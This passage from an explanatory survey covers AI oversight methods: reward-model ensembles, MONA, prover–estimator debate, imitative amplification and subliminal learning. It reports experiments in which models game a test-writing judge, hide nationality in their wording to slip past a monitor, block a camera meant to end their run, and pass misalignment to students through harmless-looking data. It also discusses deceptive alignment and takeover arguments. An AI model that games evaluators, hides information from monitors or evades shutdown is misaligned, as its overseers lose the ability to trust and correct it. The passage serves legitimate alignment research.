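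Hubinger expected the training process to be much less intelligent than the model, so he thought the most worrying attacks would come from the model. Dai replied that even a simple process could eventually find every attack with enough computing power, and that future training methods might be smarter. Hubinger still expected models to change slowly enough for an amplified earlier version to oversee each new one. Dai doubted this, since people can sometimes see where a search is heading and skip the steps in between.

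Hubinger and Dai turned out to be discussing different schemes. Hubinger had assumed the model would learn its answers by imitation, with a separate training signal for being transparent to the overseer. Dai was asking about the version that Christiano and Ought favored, which also rewards the answers and which he thought had many more kinds of flaws to exploit. Hubinger mostly agreed, and said he was more skeptical than Christiano about moving away from imitation. He still thought looking inside the model could help reveal whether it was tricking the overseer to earn its reward.

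### Combining several reward models

Practical attempts to strengthen the overseer have been much simpler. One is to train several reward models and distrust answers on which they disagree. Coste and colleagues trained five from the same pretrained network on the same comparisons, varying only the order of the data and the random starting values of the layer that outputs the score.

Suppose one of the five badly overrates an answer:

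| | Overrated answer | Better answer |
|---|---|---|
| The five scores | 10, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 |
| Average | 2.8 | 2 |
| Lowest score | 1 | 2 |
| Average minus half the variance | −3.7 | 2 |

Averaging picks the overrated answer. Using the lowest score avoids it, as does subtracting a penalty for disagreement.

Coste and colleagues tested all three rules with best-of-n, using up to 12,500 samples. Combining five reward models instead of using one raised the final gold score by up to about 30% with accurate labels and about 75% when a quarter of the labels were wrong. In the second case, averaging still led to overoptimization, but the two cautious rules did not.

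Under PPO, the cautious rules reduced overoptimization but needed a small KL penalty (weight 0.01) to prevent it. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably lowered performance. In the noisy runs, the variance among the five scores grew by about 2.5 times during training with averaging, but by only about 20% with the disagreement penalty. This suggests the policy was finding answers that only some of the reward models overrated.

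The labeling errors in this experiment were random, but each reward model turned some of them into consistent errors of its own. If five models each independently overrated 1% of answers, all five would overrate only one answer in 10 billion. But none of the three rules would catch a mistake that all five shared.

Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that ensembles of reward models reduced reward hacking but didn't eliminate it, because the models often made similar mistakes. Ensembles worked better when their models had been pretrained separately than when the models differed only in later training.

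A version that takes less compute uses one network with several scoring layers. In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), a network with three scoring layers reached about the same gold reward as three separate reward models. The layers share the rest of the network, so they would probably share any mistake that comes from it.

### Retraining on the policy's new answers

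Coste and colleagues kept their reward models fixed during training, and left open whether ensembles would help as much if trainers kept updating them. Updating is a different defense, in which people mark down answers that the policy has found and the reward model overrates, and the next reward model learns from the corrections. In the experiments by Wolf and colleagues, updating prevented the collapse in gold reward.

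If people can recognize every exploit, the policy may at worst keep moving from one exploit to another without becoming useful. The amount of labeling needed to fix the exploits depends on how widely each correction applies. Suppose the reward model overrates 10,000 kinds of answer. Fixing them all takes 10,000 rounds of retraining if each round fixes one kind, but only 14 if each round halves the number that remain.

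Retraining can correct a reward model's errors, but people will keep making the same mistakes in their ratings. In Williams and colleagues' experiments, new ratings in every round didn't stop the manipulation, because the vulnerable users kept rewarding it. On tasks too hard for people to judge unaided, an amplified overseer would have to supply the corrections, which brings back the problem of informed oversight.

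### Rewarding one step at a time

In *MONA* (short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tried to limit what a policy can gain from an overseer's mistakes without needing her to notice them. The method builds on Christiano's idea of approving actions instead of outcomes.

Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses each action to raise the total reward from that point on. An early action can therefore earn credit for making a later evaluation easier to fool. MONA trains each action only on

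immediate reward + the overseer's approval

where her approval reflects how useful she expects the action to be later. The policy can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that she judges promising in advance.

In the first experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem, then wrote a program to pass them. Another language model judged whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. Suppose any correct tests earn 1 point, and the program then earns 0.6 points if the tests are thorough and 1 if they are trivial. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives thorough tests a total of 1.6 points and trivial tests 2, so it favors trivial tests. MONA gives both kinds 1 point.

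The models behaved as this predicts. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but too simple, and its programs did badly on a separate set of high-quality tests. The MONA model earned less reward in training but wrote better programs. Both models tried the shortcut during training, but MONA didn't reinforce it.

The second test involved loan applications. The model rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to approve the loan using only the rewritten version. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality in the rewritten text.

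Neither method triggered the monitor much, but the model with ordinary training scored higher than it could have without using nationality. It had learned to describe the same finances more negatively when the applicant was English than when she was Welsh. Changing only the stated nationality greatly reduced its score. The same change made little difference to the MONA model, which scored about as well as possible without that information.

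The monitor had surprisingly little effect. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalizing them, but the model with ordinary training still didn't mention nationality and encoded it in its wording. They think this is because the original model already tended not to mention nationality.

The third test used a simple grid in which an agent earned a point for each box it pushed into a hole. A camera was supposed to end the run after the first box, but the agent could block the camera with one box and then push both in. Agents trained to look further ahead learned to block the camera, while the MONA agent did not. When Farquhar and colleagues added random errors to the approval scores, agents had to look further ahead to do the task well. Even with large errors, agents trained with some intermediate horizon performed well without cheating.

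The mistakes in the programming and camera experiments did not change. The judge always ignored how much the tests covered, and the camera always failed when blocked. MONA left these mistakes in place but removed the reward for setting up a chance to exploit them.

The overseer has to base its approval on the results it expects, not on the results that occur. In one version of the loan test, the reward for rewriting an application depended on the decision a frozen copy of the model then made. The policy learned to signal nationality to the frozen copy through the tone of its summary, even though it was no longer coordinating with its own later decisions.

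MONA also doesn't prevent cheating that takes a single step. In the programming test, a model could still write a program that recognized the test inputs and returned the expected outputs. Flattering a user also takes only one step. Larger steps give the policy more room to cheat within each step, so developers have to choose steps small enough for the overseer to judge accurately.

MONA also lowers performance. In its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that experts at first took for a mistake. An overseer would not have approved that move in advance, so a system trained with MONA would probably not have learned it. Farquhar and colleagues proposed MONA for future systems whose plans people can't evaluate, and did not recommend it for the models of early 2025.

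### Training a judge through debate

Debate gives the overseer help from AI systems that argue against each other, as Christiano suggested. In a recursive debate, one side splits a claim into smaller claims, the other chooses one to attack, and they repeat this until a judge can check the remaining claim. A dishonest debater can defeat this process with an obfuscated argument, which hides its flaw in a step that nobody can check in a reasonable time. For example, it could make a simple arithmetic claim depend on whether an enormous number is prime.

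Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed prover–estimator debate in 2025 to deal with this problem. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, describe the protocol as follows:

1. The prover makes a claim and splits it into subclaims.
2. The estimator gives the probability that each subclaim is true.
3. The prover picks the subclaim on which it thinks the estimator is most mistaken, and splits that one further.
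4. This continues until a trusted checker can decide whether the remaining claim is true.

The prover earns reward by exposing the estimator's bad probabilities, and the estimator earns reward by giving accurate ones. The estimator can therefore doubt an argument without finding the flaw. For example, if it gives each of 100 independent subclaims a 99% chance of being true, the chance that all are true is about 37%.

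An honest prover with 100 true subclaims could face the same doubt. The guarantee for honest provers therefore applies only to stable arguments, in which small changes in the subclaims' probabilities don't change the conclusion much. It also requires checkable final claims and an estimator that plays close to its best strategy. Under these conditions, honest provers gain reward on average and dishonest ones lose it.

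Guan and Hou tested whether training would produce this behavior, using reading-comprehension questions about long passages. They built both the prover and the estimator from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash served as the trusted checkers, with a majority vote over repeated checks. They trained the estimator on the checkers' verdicts with supervised learning, and the prover on rewards with GRPO.

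Neither the estimator nor the prover improved much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's average reward remained mostly negative. In a sample debate from a 3-billion-parameter version, the subclaims drifted away from the original claim, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% at every level. An 8-billion-parameter version also showed no clear progress.

Guan and Hou conclude that the theory's incentives don't match what optimization produces. Their abstract also describes agents that exploit the estimator's weaknesses, but the measurements mostly show a prover that barely changed. Its KL divergence from the original model stayed almost flat. The smallest model trained for at most 100 rounds, and its prover was updated only every fifth round, so it had no more than 20 updates.

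The results therefore show that these incentives were hard to learn from in a small experiment, but they are weak evidence about whether debate can withstand strong optimization. Noise in the checkers' verdicts probably made learning harder, and the majority vote could reduce only the errors that were redrawn with each verdict. The protocol is mainly meant to address a fixed weakness, where a well-hidden flaw can reliably fool the estimator. Guan and Hou kept the debates shallow and did not test arguments with deliberately hidden flaws. They suggest trying those only after the estimator can give accurate probabilities and the prover can split claims coherently.

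## Is the imitation version safer?

If overseers can't be made strong enough to withstand optimization, trainers could go back to training the model to imitate them. Hubinger favors this because we know what perfect imitation would produce.

### A known end point

Perfect imitative amplification would produce HCH, an endless tree of humans consulting humans. Hubinger concedes that the tree could still go wrong, depending on who is in it and what they do. But trainers choose and instruct these people, so he hopes the trainers can ensure that all the optimization comes from humans. In the approval version, by contrast, models at every level can earn more reward by persuading the humans who judge them.

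He calls a loss function "outer aligned at optimum" if every model that achieves the lowest possible loss is at least trying to do what we want. In symbols, for a loss function L,

if L(M) = min L, then M is trying to do what we want

The word "trying" allows for honest mistakes, which HCH would make too. No real model reaches the lowest possible loss, but better training methods bring models closer to it, so a loss function that is safe only because current models minimize it badly will become more dangerous. Hubinger thinks a good optimum almost rules out extremal and causal Goodhart failures, although regressional and adversarial ones can still appear before training reaches it.

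This argument has a gap, because a student that can't imitate perfectly, such as the block-stacking robot, may behave badly even if perfect imitation would produce good behavior.

Hubinger doubts that trainers could steer the approval version to HCH by having the human rate how close each answer comes to her own. She would still have to read the model's answer, which could change how she thinks about the rating. He also worries that a model trained to win approval might learn to hide facts from anyone inspecting it. But such a model might also improve the overseer's inspections by giving her more helpful information.

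Readers raised several objections to the definition and to HCH:

- A loss function that looks only at answers can't distinguish a good model from one that gives the same answers but hacks its computer first. By that standard, no such loss function is outer aligned at optimum. Hubinger replied that a model's output should include every channel through which it can affect the world. That repairs the definition, but ordinary imitation training doesn't measure all those channels.
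- Human society is also made of humans, and it often does things that no sensible person would choose.
- HCH would be trivially safe if everyone in it had instructions to answer only simple arithmetic questions. Calling it safe therefore means little without specifying what it can do. Hubinger agreed, and said that a tree of carefully instructed people is more likely to be uncompetitive than unsafe.

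Those instructions would include a ban on carrying out arbitrary computer programs. People who mechanically follow simple rules can together run any program, including one that none of them understands. They may find the ban hard to follow if each of them sees only a tiny piece of the problem, as in Christiano's proposal for protecting the overseer from attack. Hubinger thinks people would need to see more, but that could leave them more exposed to misleading arguments.

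### When the overseer searches

Even a tree of humans can contain heavy optimization if the humans search for high-scoring answers. William_S argued that this makes the two versions of amplification much more alike than they seem. He compared two ways of updating a model, where p(X) is the probability it gives to answer X:

| | "Imitation" update | Policy-gradient update |
|---|---|---|
| Answers considered | Many, drawn from all possible answers | One, drawn from the model |
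| Overseer's role | Scores each answer, and the best becomes X* | Scores the answer, X |
| Change to the model | A step along ∇p(X*) | A step along score × ∇log p(X) |

With perfect learning and unlimited computation, he said, the imitation and reward versions both converge on the overseer's highest-scoring answer. The imitation version's search eventually tries every answer, and the reward version's policy gradient keeps moving probability toward higher-scoring answers. In practice, the imitation version may learn faster from good human demonstrations, and the reward version may do better when demonstrations are poor or hard to reproduce.

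Dai, like Shah, doubted that the first update counts as imitation. He said that if the overseer searches only a little in order to stay safe, a good imitator should do the same. William_S replied that she could agree to such limits, but that someone would have to work out what a safe limited search looks like and whether it leaves the system capable enough.

Small searches can also add up over rounds of amplification, even if every model imitates the overseer perfectly. Suppose one in 1,000 of the first model's answers exploits a flaw in the overseer's judgment and gets the top score. If she considers ten answers from that model and gives the best one, she will give a bad answer about 1% of the time. The next model copies her, so when she picks the best of ten answers from it, she is effectively choosing among 100 of the original answers. The rate of bad answers rises to about 10%, and after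 a third round it reaches 63%.

Dai pointed out that an overseer can fit each search to the situation, but this is an advantage for imitation only if she can tell which searches are dangerous. In the example above, she would have to realize that the suggestions had already been through a search. Dai also worried that Christiano's plan to fix the overseer's weaknesses, in either version, could introduce new bugs, because splitting a task into pieces is like programming.

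William_S agreed with Dai that long training could find an answer that exploits the overseer, but thought this could happen in both versions. He hoped that the overseer could check each answer more thoroughly as the number of samples grew. This would work only if every misleading answer could be exposed by a finite amount of checking. He later took a middle position, using imitation for problems that people can split up and solve without a search, and falling back on approval for the rest. He worried that many problems might need the fallback.

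Christiano accepted a simple reason to think imitation is safer. A model trained to imitate won't deliberately do things the demonstrator wouldn't, while one trained with RLHF may find creative and harmful ways to earn reward. But he thought people often meant a stronger claim, that RLHF is more likely than imitation to produce a model that hides its real goals. They cited evidence such as a reward-trained model saying it didn't want to be shut down, but he didn't think this evidence supported the claim.

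### Could a copier become a dangerous planner?

So far, the danger has come from what the overseer does. David Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, raised the possibility that copying is dangerous even when the person being copied is harmless. His argument has three steps:

1. People plan, so a flexible model trained to predict their decisions should learn something close to their planning process.
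2. It probably won't learn exactly the right process.
3. It may therefore learn to plan for a goal that people don't share, and such a planner could be dangerous.

A model trained to imitate a person who plans only a few years ahead might learn to plan with no time limit. A planner without the limit may be simpler to describe, and training tends to favor simple explanations. Krueger was quite unsure how much this matters. Small mistakes in copying might be harmless, and designers might be able to choose models that can't learn to plan this way.

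Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, take the opposite view. They argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few who did would let everyone die. An AI that did both would therefore be a terrible imitation of a human, and training pushes an advanced imitator to be a good one. They also respond to six arguments against their conclusion, including Krueger's.

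They reply to Krueger that human behavior is easy to distinguish from that of an unlimited planner. People spend hours on the wording of a paper, but they don't first take over the world to make sure they can finish it. An imitator also has to fit all of its training data, and a theory in which people act like people in most situations but like perfect planners in a few is more complicated than one in which they always act like people.

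When a reader made a similar point years earlier, Krueger called it a very good argument but suggested that a neural network might learn in jumps. It could learn to plan before it learns the limits that people put on planning, which would leave a dangerous period in between. Trainers could normally wait until training ends before letting the model act, but amplification makes this harder because half-trained copies of the model advise the overseer throughout training.

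Another argument that Cohen and Hutter contest comes from Hubinger and colleagues' work on deceptive alignment. A network might contain an agent with its own goal, which imitates people accurately during training so that training won't change it, and then pursues the goal once the model is in use. Cohen and Hutter make two main objections:

- The agent would have to believe that it runs on a computer on Earth, that its answers in training affect its parameters, and that its later answers will affect the world. Nothing about predicting people well requires these beliefs.
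- Some other part of the network must work out what a person would do, and during training the agent's only useful job is to approve the result. A fixed "yes" would do this equally well, so training should wear the agent away.

They admit that the second objection isn't decisive, because it depends on how the network is built and gets more complicated when the two parts share parameters. The first objection seems weaker for language models, because their training data includes a great deal of text about how people train and deploy such models, and they could acquire the beliefs from that text without inferring them.

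Cohen and Hutter answer the other four arguments more briefly:

| Argument | Reply |
|---|---|
| Good prediction requires deciding what to think about. The part of the model that decides has a goal, and controlling humanity would help it reach that goal. | Its choices have only ever had visible effects inside the computation, so the simplest view it could take is that they affect nothing else. |
| The imitator may come to believe that simulated beings are producing its data. Those beings could match human behavior for a while, then insert harmful "mistakes". | It's simpler to suppose that the data come from a world like ours than from beings who chose to imitate one. |
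| An imitator of human writing may decide that it is in a story about an AI that takes over the world, and continue the story. | The human author doesn't know how to take over the world, so the story won't contain a plan that works. |
| A model that can imitate human planning must contain a planner, which could make plans of its own. | The planner works out what an imagined person would do. Nothing inside the model carries out the plan. |

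Christiano made the second argument, but he considers it only possibly correct for the AI systems people will actually build. Hubinger also leaves the question open, because the argument concerns an ideal predictor that no computer could run.

Cohen also led the research on KL penalties in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, and its findings are compatible with his defense of imitation. The danger it identified comes from the small weight an ideal imitator gives to the theory that the person it imitates will someday start maximizing reward. If that weight is one in a million, the imitator acts on the theory about one time in a million, but a reward-trained policy can act on it every time while staying within 14 nats of the imitator. Together, the results suggest that an imitator can be much safer by itself than as the starting point for reinforcement learning.

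A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum agreed that imitation is probably safe, but objected to the main argument. The reader suggested that perhaps no human has controlled humanity only because none has been able to, in which case we can learn little from history about what a person, or a good copy of one, would do with much greater abilities. Another reader replied that most people stop seeking power long before that point, and that people usually gain power gradually.

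The objection matters most for amplification, where the model copies a person who has the help of many AI assistants. No human has had such help, so we can infer less from history about how that person would behave. Cohen and Hutter's argument applies best to the first round, when the overseer is still an ordinary person.

### Traits that pass through harmless data

Amplification creates a further risk, because after the first round each model learns from answers that earlier models helped to write. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues found that models can pass on traits through data that seems unrelated to those traits, which they called subliminal learning.

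*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic experiment. Researchers tell a teacher model to love cats, then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any output that contains more than numbers and separators, and train a student model to imitate the rest. When asked for its favorite animal, the student sometimes says cats. Cloud and colleagues found that students could also pick up misaligned behavior from a misaligned teacher's numbers, code or reasoning.

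A short calculation suggests how this could happen when the teacher and student start out identical. Suppose the teacher's parameters have since changed by a small amount δ. On the training inputs, its outputs then differ from the student's by about Jδ, where J is the matrix of how much each output changes with each parameter. One step of training the student to reduce the squared difference changes its parameters by

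step = η JᵀJδ

where η is the learning rate. To see whether the student moves in the teacher's direction, we take the dot product with δ:

δ · step = η |Jδ|² ≥ 0

Under this approximation, the student never moves in the opposite direction, whatever the training inputs are about. The calculation doesn't show that the student will move far enough to acquire a particular trait.

Nief and colleagues found that the effect was fragile. When they used LoRA, which trains a small add-on instead of the whole network, the effect was strongest for add-ons of intermediate size. It disappeared when they trained the whole network. It also depended heavily on context. A Qwen model mentioned wolves 8.9% of the time before training. They then trained it, using Qwen's usual system prompt, on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves. Afterward, it mentioned wolves 50.4% of the time with the same prompt,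 but only 12.9% with an empty one.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, got transfer without LoRA, by training every parameter of a much smaller model. They also found transfer between models that didn't start out identical, although it was weaker and less common. The table counts the runs in which the student favored the teacher's animal more than any untreated student did:

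| Teacher and student | Share of runs | Median rise in those runs, points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting parameters, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting parameters and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 |

Chance alone would produce far fewer such runs in every row. The results show that subliminal learning can occur without LoRA and without identical starting points, but not that it is strong in large models when every parameter is trained.

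The evidence for misalignment is more worrying than a fondness for animals. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, trained teachers to give bad advice or bad critiques about medicine or sports. The students started from the same original model as the teachers and learned from them on harmless prompts, in one of three ways. When students learned from the teacher's written answers to varied questions, another model first removed any misaligned ones. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the table shows how often students gave coherent but misaligned answers afterward:

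| Training method | Varied questions | Math problems |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating the teacher's answers | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| On-policy distillation | 67.2% | 24.5% |
| Matching the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token | 71.5% | 31.8% |

The original model gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time, and the teachers did so 83.3% of the time. On the varied questions, the methods that gave students more information about the teacher's probabilities transmitted more of its misalignment. On-policy distillation transmitted misalignment even though the student never trained on anything the teacher had written. Removing the student's own misaligned answers before each update didn't help.

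Some of the transfer on varied questions may have come from slightly bad answers that the filter missed. This explanation is less plausible for math problems, where the rate was still well above the original model's. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that hidden traits can survive accurate paraphrasing, so filtering by meaning may not remove them.

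Imitative amplification seems vulnerable to this problem. If one model in the series acquires a bad trait, its successors could inherit it through answers that look fine to human overseers. The strength of this effect is unknown, because the experiments didn't include a human who rewrites or combines the models' answers. The approval version isn't clearly safer, since researchers have also found hidden transfer through preference data.

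The same mechanism can also reduce misalignment. When Askin and colleagues trained misaligned students on harmless prompts with an aligned teacher, all three methods brought misalignment back to near its original level. An amplification scheme that kept a trusted early model could perhaps use it as the teacher, if that model really was aligned.

### Approving plans before they happen

In 2026, the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes assessed approval differently. He rejects amplification altogether because he doesn't think it can produce AI powerful enough to matter much, but he thinks one idea behind the approval version is worth saving.

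The idea, which the researcher Abram Demski set out in 2018, depends on when the human judges the AI's actions. If an AI tries to get a high rating after it acts, it can succeed by deceiving or brainwashing her. If it instead chooses plans that she would approve of now, a plan to brainwash her would get a low rating, because she hasn't been brainwashed yet.

Byrnes thinks human pride sometimes works like this. Someone who admires an honest friend may want the friend's approval, but not enough to lie for it. He imagines what the friend would think of the lie, and that deters him from telling it. People can be both intelligent and motivated in this way, so Byrnes thinks a brain-like AI might be too.

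A real AI would consider too many plans for a person to judge, so it would need a learned model of her judgment. It would then be searching for plans that score well with an imperfect model, which brings back a familiar problem. She also couldn't judge a plan she didn't understand, such as a step in inventing a new technology. Dai asked what would correct the imagined approval if it drifted from what is good. Byrnes offers a case study of how the mechanism works in people, and says he has no plan for turning it into safe AI.
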